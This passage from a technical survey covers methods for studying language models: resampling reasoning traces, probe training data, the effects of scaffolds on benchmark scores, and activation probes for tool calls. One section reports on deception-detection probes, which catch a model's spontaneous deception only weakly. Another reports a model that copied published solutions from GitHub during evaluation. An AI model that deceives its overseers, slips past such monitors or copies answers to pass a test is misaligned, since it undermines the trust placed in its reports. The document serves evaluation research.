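D is the same divergence as in the importance formula, and E is the average over the sampled responses. If S_A and S_B are the rates of some behaviour under the two prompts, then

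| S_A − S_B | ≤ √(K/2)

This is a standard result in information theory. A divergence of 0.0002 per token would be hard to notice at any single position, but over 1,000 tokens it gives K = 0.2, which allows the rates to differ by as much as 32 percentage points. So forward passes can rule out a large change in behaviour when K is very small, but not when it is moderate. The average has to cover many sampled responses, because a single response may not include the positions where the prompts lead to different predictions.

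### Following the answer as the text grows

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, resampled at regular intervals to track how the likely answers change. They ran 16 open-weight models on four sets of questions, cut each response every 16 tokens, and sampled 16 continuations at each cut. In one example, most continuations from early cuts ended in the answer 12, and most from later cuts ended in 18. The final answer alone would not show this change. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, would not show it either, because a 90%–10% split has the same entropy whichever answer is ahead.

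The team sorted responses by whether the correct answer was the most likely one at each cut. In some wrong responses it never was, while in others it was the most likely at the end but the model happened to sample a different answer. Both count as failures in an evaluation, but an interpretability researcher would look for different things in them. Models with similar accuracy had quite different proportions of these cases.

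The responses also varied more within a single model and task than between models or between tasks, on every measure the team used. This seems to support the case against relying on one text, but the team sampled only one response per question, so the variation includes differences between questions as well as between runs. With 16 continuations, a share near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so the lead can change by chance when two answers are almost level. Some of the apparent changes of direction are therefore probably noise.

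In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared the measured importance of a step with the importance a reader would give it. They define a step's advantage as the probability of reaching the response's final answer after the step, minus the probability just before it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. One remark left the probability unchanged, while the other led the model to a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

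Language models were poor at identifying such steps by reading the text. Only about 1.8% of the steps in the main test changed the probability by a clear margin, and the researchers scored each model by how highly it ranked those steps. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the limit set by measurement noise. Training helped mainly for responses that ended in a wrong answer, where scores reached 0.28 to 0.30 against a limit of about 0.6. For correct responses, scores reached only 0.065 to 0.10 against a limit of 0.51 to 0.64. Researchers who read the text to choose which sentence's activations to study are therefore likely to choose the wrong sentence.

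Du, Hoyle and colleagues found that turning on reasoning mode in Qwen3-1.7B raised the share of responses that were already likely to be correct at the first step from 24% to 61%. They also conclude that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins, but their measurements don't support this, because the probability at the first step depends on all the reasoning the model has yet to write. A model that needs 200 lines of arithmetic and never makes a mistake has a high probability of success from the start, even though it doesn't have the answer yet. They make a similar point when they note that a step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Forcing an early answer, or probing for it, would be a better test of whether the network had already solved the problem.

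Du, Hoyle and colleagues also studied hints. On 100 moral dilemmas, 58% of responses had at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. When the prompt included an expert's opinion, only 15% did, which suggests that the opinion determined most answers from the start. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that a hint's influence built up gradually. Apart from the different models and questions, the likely reason for the difference is that Macar's team removed the hint before resampling, so only the reasoning could carry its influence. Du, Hoyle and colleagues left the opinion in the prompt, where it could affect every continuation.

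### Probes trained on text from elsewhere

Text is on-policy for a network if that network produced it in the configuration under study. All other text is off-policy. Researchers often train probes on off-policy text, because labelled collections already exist, and then apply the probes to text the network writes.

The same tokens give the same activations whoever wrote them, so if a probe works worse on a model's own text, the cause must be a difference in the texts. A model's own replies have a particular style, follow its earlier reasoning and contain few tokens to which it assigns low probability. Text written by people or by another model may have none of these properties, and may show the behaviour more obviously.

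*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of training data for detecting deception, in models with 8 and 70 billion weights. For each size, the researchers built one detector from the model's own replies and another from DolusChat, a fixed dataset. Most of the deceptive replies in the test came from runs with an added instruction to deceive. On these, the detectors' AUC ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The results were much worse when the model deceived without an instruction:

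| Model size | Detector trained on the model's own text | Detector trained on DolusChat |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 70 billion | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Training on the model's own text helped, especially for the larger model, but none of the four detectors would be reliable in use. Whether someone had told the model to deceive affected detection more than the source of the training text did. A single overall score would hide the effect of instruction, because only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test replies from the smaller model were spontaneous. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 on instructed deception and 0.61 on spontaneous deception would score about 0.92 on that mixture.

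Other researchers have had better results. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and achieved AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that the probes had not seen. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tests included scenarios, such as insider trading, in which the model deceived without being told to. An insider who hides a trade may have a clearer reason to lie than a chatbot giving a misleading reply, which could make the deception easier to detect. The models and datasets also differ, so it is hard to say which factor matters most. A high score in one scenario does not establish that a probe detects deception in general.

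The instructions used to produce the training data also have a large effect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well their deception probes performed. A single general-purpose probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, although the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

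*The Truth Was Never Gone* identifies a problem that more data of the same kind can't solve. If a probe is trained only on cases in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is always also the answer the task calls for, so the probe could be tracking either one. In a task that calls for lying, the two answers are opposites, so a probe with an AUC of 0.9 against the answer the task calls for must have an AUC of 0.1 against the truth. Someone who assumed that the probe tracked truth might conclude that the network no longer represented the truth, when the probe may have been tracking the answer the task called for.

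Training data therefore needs cases in which the competing explanations give different labels. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* uses a suitable design for one such comparison. It trains probes on instructed deception and on spontaneous deception, then tests each probe on the other kind of text. It also tries to steer the models and finds that success at detecting deception does not guarantee success at controlling it, so a probe that transfers well may still be of little use for changing behaviour.

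### Choosing the samples, the temperature and the positions

The number of continuations needed depends on how small a change the researcher wants to detect. By the formula that Du, Hoyle and colleagues use, detecting a change of size δ in a rate near 50% takes about 3.92/δ² continuations before the step and as many after it. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

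| Continuations at each position | Smallest change usually detected |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 percentage points |
| 100 | 20 percentage points |
| 392 | 10 percentage points |
| 1,568 | 5 percentage points |

Generating this many continuations for every sentence takes a lot of compute. At 100 per sentence, an average response in *Thought Anchors* would need about 14,400 continuations. If each were as long as the text it replaced, they would total about 30 million tokens, compared with 4,200 in the response itself.

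Researchers can draw fewer samples at each position by pooling neighbouring positions. Du, Hoyle and colleagues sampled 50 continuations per step and assumed that the probability stays level between sudden jumps. Twenty-five level steps then provide 1,250 continuations, enough to detect a jump of 10 percentage points. But when they simulated a gradual rise over five steps, their method wrongly attributed it to a single step 81% of the time. They estimate that 4% to 13% of real responses contain such a rise.

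If the claim is about a type of sentence, it may be better to use many texts and few continuations per sentence. To study how Qwen3-8B assesses job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the effects within each group. These averages can show that calling an applicant overqualified tends to lead to rejection, but they provide little evidence about any one text.

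The temperature and any rule for discarding unlikely tokens should normally match those used in the evaluation. A common rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, often 0.95. In the example with scores of 2 and 1, this rule keeps both tokens at temperature 1. At temperature 0.3, the higher-scoring token has a probability of about 97%, so the rule discards the other and the choice becomes greedy, which readers could not tell from the temperature alone.

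Resampling is of little use when the evaluation runs at temperature zero, because every continuation is the same apart from differences caused by rounding. Researchers can instead replace a sentence and let the model continue greedily, which shows what the deployed system would do after that change. Resampling the same text at temperature 0.7 would test a different system. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 spread the continuations over more answers and made one answer become dominant later. The effect on accuracy varied between the four models they tested.

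Researchers can sometimes reuse samples drawn at another temperature. They weight each text by the ratio of its probabilities at the two temperatures, which they can compute from forward passes. In the opening example, a run that makes all ten correct choices is about 6.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 1, so a run sampled at 1 would count 6.4 times in an estimate for 0.5. Over hundreds of tokens, the weights become so uneven that a few texts determine the result, and sampling again is better.

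A reasonable way to choose positions is to sample at widely spaced cuts, find where the outcome rate changes, and then sample more densely around those points. Researchers can then compare activations recorded just before and after a change with activations from similar sentences where the rate stayed the same. Positions after the model has settled on an answer add little, and Bogdan and colleagues excluded sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. They also studied only problems of intermediate difficulty, so their results may not hold for questions that the model nearly always gets right.

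Researchers should compare the internal measurement at each chosen position with the outcome rate over many continuations, because a single outcome can make a good probe look bad. Suppose half of the positions have a success rate of 40% and the other half 60%, and a probe identifies the two kinds perfectly. If each position has only one sampled outcome, the probe's AUC for predicting success is 0.60. No probe of the activations at those positions could do better, because the program has not yet drawn the tokens that decide the outcome.

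## Separating the model's part of a score from the scaffold's

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one scaffold, the Standard harness, and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter harness. Both scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a page by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on whether the player finishes and on how few actions it needs.

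### Which number describes Astra

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model's own notes are all it keeps from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much Astra reasons. ARC Prize reports both harnesses at every setting:

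| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort, changing the harness adds between 36 and 81 percentage points. Changing the effort affects the score a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. The adapter runs cost less at every setting.

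OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9% as the model's score. ARC Prize compares companies' models using the Standard harness and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes further and attributes the score to the harness.

That headline overstates the case, because the same weights, not the adapter, choose the actions in both conditions. The 99.9% shows that they can solve almost everything if the network can still use its earlier reasoning. With the Standard harness, the network presumably has to reconstruct some of that reasoning from its notes. Both scores therefore describe the same weights on different inputs.

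The choice of harness matters most when comparing models. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that Sol did badly because the official harness discarded its reasoning and did not condense long conversations. Tripling 7.8% would give about 23%, so these two settings alone probably don't explain Astra's result, although OpenAI may have tested Sol on a different set of games.

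### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can also do so much of a task that the score does not measure the model at all. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. A script with no language model scored 96.8, while the two leading models each scored 97.5.

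The researchers then ran seven models on one of the tasks with the original scaffold and with a slimmer one that left these steps to the model. They scored each submission from 0 to 1 by comparing its records with the correct ones. With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical data and scored 1. With the slimmer scaffold, four models still scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.

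The slimmer scaffold also affects the score. It requires the model to write out every cleaned record again, and Llama often fetched most of the records but submitted none. On a task with 750 records, the full output would have exceeded the output limit, so no model could have done well. Removing parts of a scaffold adds demands that may have little to do with the ability an evaluator wants to measure.

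### Experiments that change only the scaffold

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on 139 questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with three scaffolds and three attempts per question. The first scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The second gives the same model the three roles of planning, carrying out subtasks and reviewing progress. The third has the model write a plan without tools, then passes the plan to a fresh prompt for execution. Starace turned reasoning mode off throughout and published predictions before collecting data.

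The largest gap was 28 percentage points, on the level 2 questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. These scores exclude runs that failed because the evaluation software couldn't read certain error codes from Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, which is probably too low because the failures mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. But the failures occurred when the model fetched web pages, so excluding them may have removed some of the harder attempts, and 28 points could be too high.

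The ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had an interactive web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had identical tools, including a search tool and a text editor. Those two did about equally well with Opus in Starace's regression, so the tools may account for much of the 28 points. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are clearer evidence that the scaffold's structure matters. On level 2 it scored 75.2% with the three-role scaffold and 86.0% with the planner, and the software fault didn't affect Gemini's runs.

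Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the broken runs excluded, the gaps between the best and worst scaffolds for Anthropic's models were:

| Model, from weakest to strongest | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions and failed on the harder ones, where a strong model still had room to improve. But this doesn't show that stronger models generally depend more on scaffolds, because GPT-5.5, another leading model, had a gap of only 6 points on level 2.

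Some other comparisons are too small to show much. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested three models with the four scaffolds supplied with tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold but came last under another. Each combination ran only once on each of 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. If all four scaffolds were equally good and every task had a 50% chance of success, the best and worst scores would differ by about 0.27 on average. Real tasks are more predictable, so chance would produce a smaller gap, but the researchers estimated that the noise was about as large as the spread, and their tests found no significant difference.

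Public leaderboards show larger gaps, with less control over what else changed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collect several examples from benchmarks where agents repair real software. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks. On a 50-task version of the benchmark, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% with the leaderboard's own general-purpose scaffold.

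### Estimating separate effects for models and scaffolds

The simplest way to divide a score between model and scaffold is to assume that their effects add up:

y = μ + α_scaffold + β_model

Here μ is the overall mean, α is the number of points a scaffold adds or subtracts, and β is the number a model adds or subtracts. The α values average zero, as do the β values. For example, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice for each combination. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks, the improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to earlier states.

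| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Mean | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

Because every model ran with every scaffold, the effect of each model or scaffold is its mean score minus the overall mean. The full scaffold adds 5.1 points and GLM-5.1 adds 0.1, so adding both to the overall mean predicts 63.2% for the two together. The actual score was 65.5%. The 2.3-point difference is partly noise and partly interaction, which means that a scaffold helps some models more than others.

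The scaffold effects span 10 points here and the model effects less than 2. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. They had chosen models with similar leaderboard scores and deliberately different scaffolds, so a large ratio was likely, and they don't claim that it is universal. They also count six cases, out of nine possible, in which changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models. Three of these depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 runs.

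The fit is harder to interpret when most combinations are missing. If scaffold A had run only with model 1 and scaffold B only with model 2, a higher score for B could come from either the scaffold or the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied the fit to scores that development teams had submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Only 61 of the 134 submissions had a single usable model name. To separate the two effects, they restricted the fit to 20 combinations of 10 scaffolds and 7 models that were linked through shared models or scaffolds. The estimated model effects spanned 47.9 points and the scaffold effects 37.6.

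Liu and colleagues conclude that the two ranges are of the same order, and are careful not to call them causal effects. Teams choose the model and the scaffold together, and a team that spends months on its scaffold may also have better access to the latest model. The fit explains 98.9% of the variance in the 20 scores, but it estimates 16 independent numbers from those scores, so it would follow them closely even if the effects of model and scaffold did not add. The usual correction for the number of estimates lowers the figure to about 95%.

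The assumption that a scaffold changes every model's score by the same amount often fails. Liu and colleagues found a significant interaction between scaffold and model in six of nine cases where two scaffolds had each run with the same two models. A scaffold called epam-ai-run beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks out of 500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. The order of epam-ai-run and a third scaffold, Agentless, reversed when GPT-4o replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With interactions like these, no fixed correction for each scaffold could recover a single ranking of the models.

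Scaffold names are as unreliable as model names. Three submissions of epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on different dates solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged over 29.8 points across all nine of its scaffolds, while the top thirty submissions on the leaderboard span 8.8 points.

Another problem is that percentages stop at 100. A scaffold that raises a weak model from 50% to 73% can't add 23 points to a model that already scores 95%. Statisticians often add effects to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead. On that scale, a change from 50% to 73% is the same size as one from 95% to 98.1%. This removes the interactions that come only from the ceiling. If two models swap ranks when the scaffold changes, they still swap on the log-odds scale, because it preserves order.

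### Whether scaffolds agree on the ranking

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use the log-odds scale and include the interactions in their model. They analysed 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. One of their measures, inter-scaffold reliability, shows how far two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models if both ran the same n tasks:

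r = (V_M + V_MT/n) / (V_M + V_MT/n + V_MS + V_E/n)

V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_MT reflects how much a model's advantage changes from task to task, and V_MS how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold. V_E is the remaining variation in individual runs. With many tasks, the terms divided by n are close to zero, so r is approximately V_M / (V_M + V_MS). That gives an r of 0.8 if V_M is 4 and V_MS is 1, and 0.2 if the values are swapped.

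If one scaffold raised every model's score by the same amount, the ranking and the measure r would stay the same. A high r therefore doesn't mean that a model will get the same score with another scaffold.

The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web navigation, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests scientific programming. A shortage of tasks can't explain the low value, since Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks and CORE-Bench Hard only 45. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

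The formula therefore implies that lasting differences between models are small on Online-Mind2Web compared with how much each model's advantage depends on the scaffold. The 13 models tested there may be closer in ability than the 34 tested on CORE-Bench Hard. The scaffolds may also present web pages in ways that suit different models. Two scaffolds are too few to show which explanation is right, and they make the 95% interval wide (0.004 to 0.577). The CORE-Bench Hard interval (0.631 to 0.947) lies entirely above it, so the difference between the benchmarks is probably real.

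Hardy and colleagues estimated that rankings of complete systems were much more reliable (0.935 to 0.994) than rankings of the underlying models (0.148 to 0.841). A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which model and scaffold to buy together even when it is a poor guide to which network is better. The scaffold also seems to have more effect than the model on which tasks a system solves (with 84% probability in their analysis), even where it makes little difference to the total score.

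Other evidence suggests that rankings can be stable. Starace cites work by Ndzomga on 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but preserved the rankings. Starace also cites a study by Gringras of 62,808 runs on safety benchmarks, in which the scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

### Similar accuracy at a different cost

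Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) also found, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, that changing the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models. Their benchmark has 642 tasks and revises an earlier software benchmark of 731 tasks, 480 of which they repaired or removed.

Their main results name the scaffold beside each model. The Hard column covers a subset of 51 difficult tasks.

| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks | Hard |
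|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% |
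| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

On the original SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The difference may be partly a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 97.5% of the tasks can gain at most 2.5 points from a better scaffold. A worse scaffold could still lower its score, though, so the finding is some evidence that current open-weight models can do this work with any reasonable scaffold. It doesn't show that this holds on harder tasks or for closed models.

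The table can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. All the OpenAI models ran in OpenAI's own Codex, and all the Anthropic models except Haiku 5.5 ran in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Opus 5's lead over Kimi K3 is therefore a lead of one system over another.

The rest of the configuration can affect a score even when the choice of scaffold doesn't. While repairing the tasks, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The difference of 114 tasks is about 16% of the original benchmark, so network access also has to match between two evaluations.

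### Choosing scaffolds to suit the claim

An evaluator making a claim about a product should use the scaffold that customers will use, because models may rank differently with another one.

A claim about the network needs more than one scaffold, but the number depends on the benchmark. If r is the inter-scaffold reliability with many tasks, the formula above implies that averaging over k scaffolds gives a ranking with reliability

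R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On CORE-Bench Hard, where r is 0.852, using two scaffolds would raise reliability to about 0.92. On Online-Mind2Web, five scaffolds would give a reliability of only 0.47 and ten would give 0.64, so an evaluator might do better to compare complete systems or add other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. That ranking would cover agent tasks in general and would add little information about web navigation.

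Averaging across scaffolds helps show which network tends to do better, but not what a network can do at all. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, so the relevant evidence is how it performs with the best scaffold. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, that would be the Provider Adapter. This evidence counts only if the scaffold isn't doing the work itself, which the original ComtradeBench scaffold was. An easy way to check is to run a simple script in place of the model.

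A small experiment can often show whether a ranking of models depends on the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing at least two models on at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks, execution environment and stopping rules. If the ranking changes between scaffolds by more than repeated runs would explain, the evaluator should name the scaffold in every claim. Anyone connecting the score to a finding about the network's internals also needs to know which scaffold supplied the inputs.

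### Should papers have to disclose the harness?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that scores for long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the evaluators disclose the harness. They propose a Harness Card to accompany every result. It would describe the execution environment and step limits, the tools, how the harness builds and shortens the context, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks the model's work, and which actions need permission. Evaluators comparing models should also use one harness for all of them or vary it systematically.

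The researchers doubt that the problem will disappear as models learn to manage their own context and recover from errors. They point out that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and they argue that recovery from errors is a property of the harness. Starace's results on the harder GAIA questions support the view that strong models can still depend on scaffolds. But recovery depends on the network too. On the ComtradeBench task where GPT-4o scored 0.4, it always began by requesting page 0 of data that started at page 1. In 14 of 30 runs it tried another page and succeeded, and in the other 16 it repeated the same request until it gave up. Four other models solved the task every time with the same scaffold.

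A standard harness would not remove the need for disclosure, because it would need a card too. The Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch AI's recommendation to use mini-swe-agent are attempts to set a standard. A standard makes comparisons much easier, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that any standard will suit some models better than others. Astra's results support this, since an interface that is the same for every company discards reasoning that OpenAI designed its models to keep.

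Critics could also say that interactions are too small to affect rankings. The evidence for this differs between benchmarks. The reversals in the three-by-three experiment are weak support for either side. Hardy and colleagues' estimates suggest that one scaffold may be enough on CORE-Bench Hard but is far from enough on Online-Mind2Web. Finding out which case applies to a new benchmark requires trying a second scaffold.

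Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that separating a model from its harness may seem artificial for claims about deployed agents, since users always meet a model inside some harness, but they argue that a leaderboard meant to rank models has to isolate the model's contribution. Disclosing the harness isn't enough to do this, because a reader who knows that two scores came from different harnesses still can't work out how much of the gap the harnesses caused. Disclosure mainly prevents false comparisons, such as 99.9% against 7.8%, and lets other researchers see what they would have to rerun.

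## Measuring activations during tool use and safety tests

An agent that writes ten replies of 500 tokens each needs 5,000 forward passes, far too many to study closely. Researchers usually pick the moment just before a tool call, because one decision there can change the rest of the run. They also have to choose whether the text leading up to the call comes from the agent itself or from a transcript that someone prepared earlier, which affects what they can explain using the activations.

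### Whether a task needs a tool

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, took prepared multi-step transcripts from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset and cut each one just before the next action. They ran GPT-OSS 20B and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B on the remaining text, averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens, and used public sparse autoencoders to break the averages into features. A probe then used these features to predict whether the next step needed a tool. It was right on 75.3% of held-out steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, compared with about 51% for always giving the more common answer.

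Probes on the unprocessed activations were more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater kept the autoencoders so that someone auditing an agent could see which features had triggered an alarm. However, several of the top features for GPT-OSS had labels such as "numbers and numerical data", which have no obvious connection with tools.

The correct answers came from the dataset, so the probe learned when a task calls for a tool, which may differ from when GPT-OSS or Gemma would use one. When GPT-OSS acted in 760 held-out episodes, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three quarters of these failures, and Tatsat and Shater suggest using it to catch omissions. But in the main test it also flagged 74% of steps that needed a tool, so the signal seems about as strong whether GPT-OSS is going to skip the call or make it. The probe may be detecting what the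 user has asked for rather than what the network is about to do.

Two other results are weaker than they look because most of the examples had the same label. On a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the probe agreed with the labels on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. Judging by the error rates reported for the two models, about 88% of those steps needed a tool, so always predicting "tool needed" would match the probe's accuracy for GPT-OSS and beat it for Gemma. Another probe sorted tool calls into low, medium and high risk with 90.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS, but 88.8% of the calls were low risk. More usefully, it identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

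Tatsat and Shater also set the most important features to zero and ran the probe again. Removing ten features changed 4 of 10 predictions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed only 1 of 10 for Gemma. They did not feed the altered activations back into the network, so, as they point out, the test shows which features the probe relies on but not which ones cause a tool call.

### Whether the network will call one

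Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, intervened on the network itself. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. In this mode, the model starts every tool call with a special token, so the first token of its reply shows whether it is calling a tool. They built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed in one word, such as "write" or "discuss", and kept only pairs in which that word determined whether Qwen called a tool.

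Copying the layer-24 activations at the last prompt token from the "write" version to the "discuss" version produced a tool call in every held-out pair. The researchers then averaged the difference in these activations between the two versions over 300 pairs to get a single vector. On the 200 held-out pairs, adding the vector raised the tool-call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate from 100% to 0%.

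Gong and colleagues also tested the same vector on a harder case than short requests chosen for their clear contrast. They used customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 available tools, and applied the vector at points where Qwen had to decide what to do next. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the tool calls, and adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where Qwen would otherwise have written text. Subtracting and adding a random vector of the same length changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively.

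The direction therefore still has an effect in long conversations, but it no longer determines whether the model calls a tool. The effect also varied across six other models, each with its own vector: subtracting the vector prevented 61.3% to 97.0% of calls, and adding it produced calls on 7.5% to 92.0% of text turns. An effect size measured on one-word pairs is a poor predictor of the effect in an agent's run.

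Tool use also depends on the tool instructions in the prompt. With the full instructions, Qwen's average probability of opening with a tool call was 85% on neutral coding requests. Without the template that shows how to format a call, the probability was less than one in a million. With only that template, it was above 99% even for requests to "discuss" the code. The vector acts on a tendency that the scaffold's text creates, so a study of tool use has to include that text.

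Gong and colleagues scored only the first token of each reply. They did not test whether the network chose the right tool, gave valid arguments or completed the task. An agent that reasons before acting would also decide later, after sampling many tokens.

### A web agent that invents page elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) recorded activations from an agent's own runs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carried out tasks on live websites, with up to ten steps per task. Each prompt listed the actions available on the page, with an instruction to choose one. In 300 runs, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't one of the options.

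A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these inventions with an AUC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Its labels recorded what this agent did on these inputs, so it predicts the agent's behaviour, which the Nemotron probe was not trained to do.

Aghzal and colleagues also steered the model along a probe's direction. This corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid actions into invented ones. If those rates held for all the actions, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.6%. A corrected action is on the list but may not help with the task.

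When the researchers changed the list from a structured data format to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction was partly tied to the format, so a finding from one scaffold may not hold in another, even with the same weights and websites.

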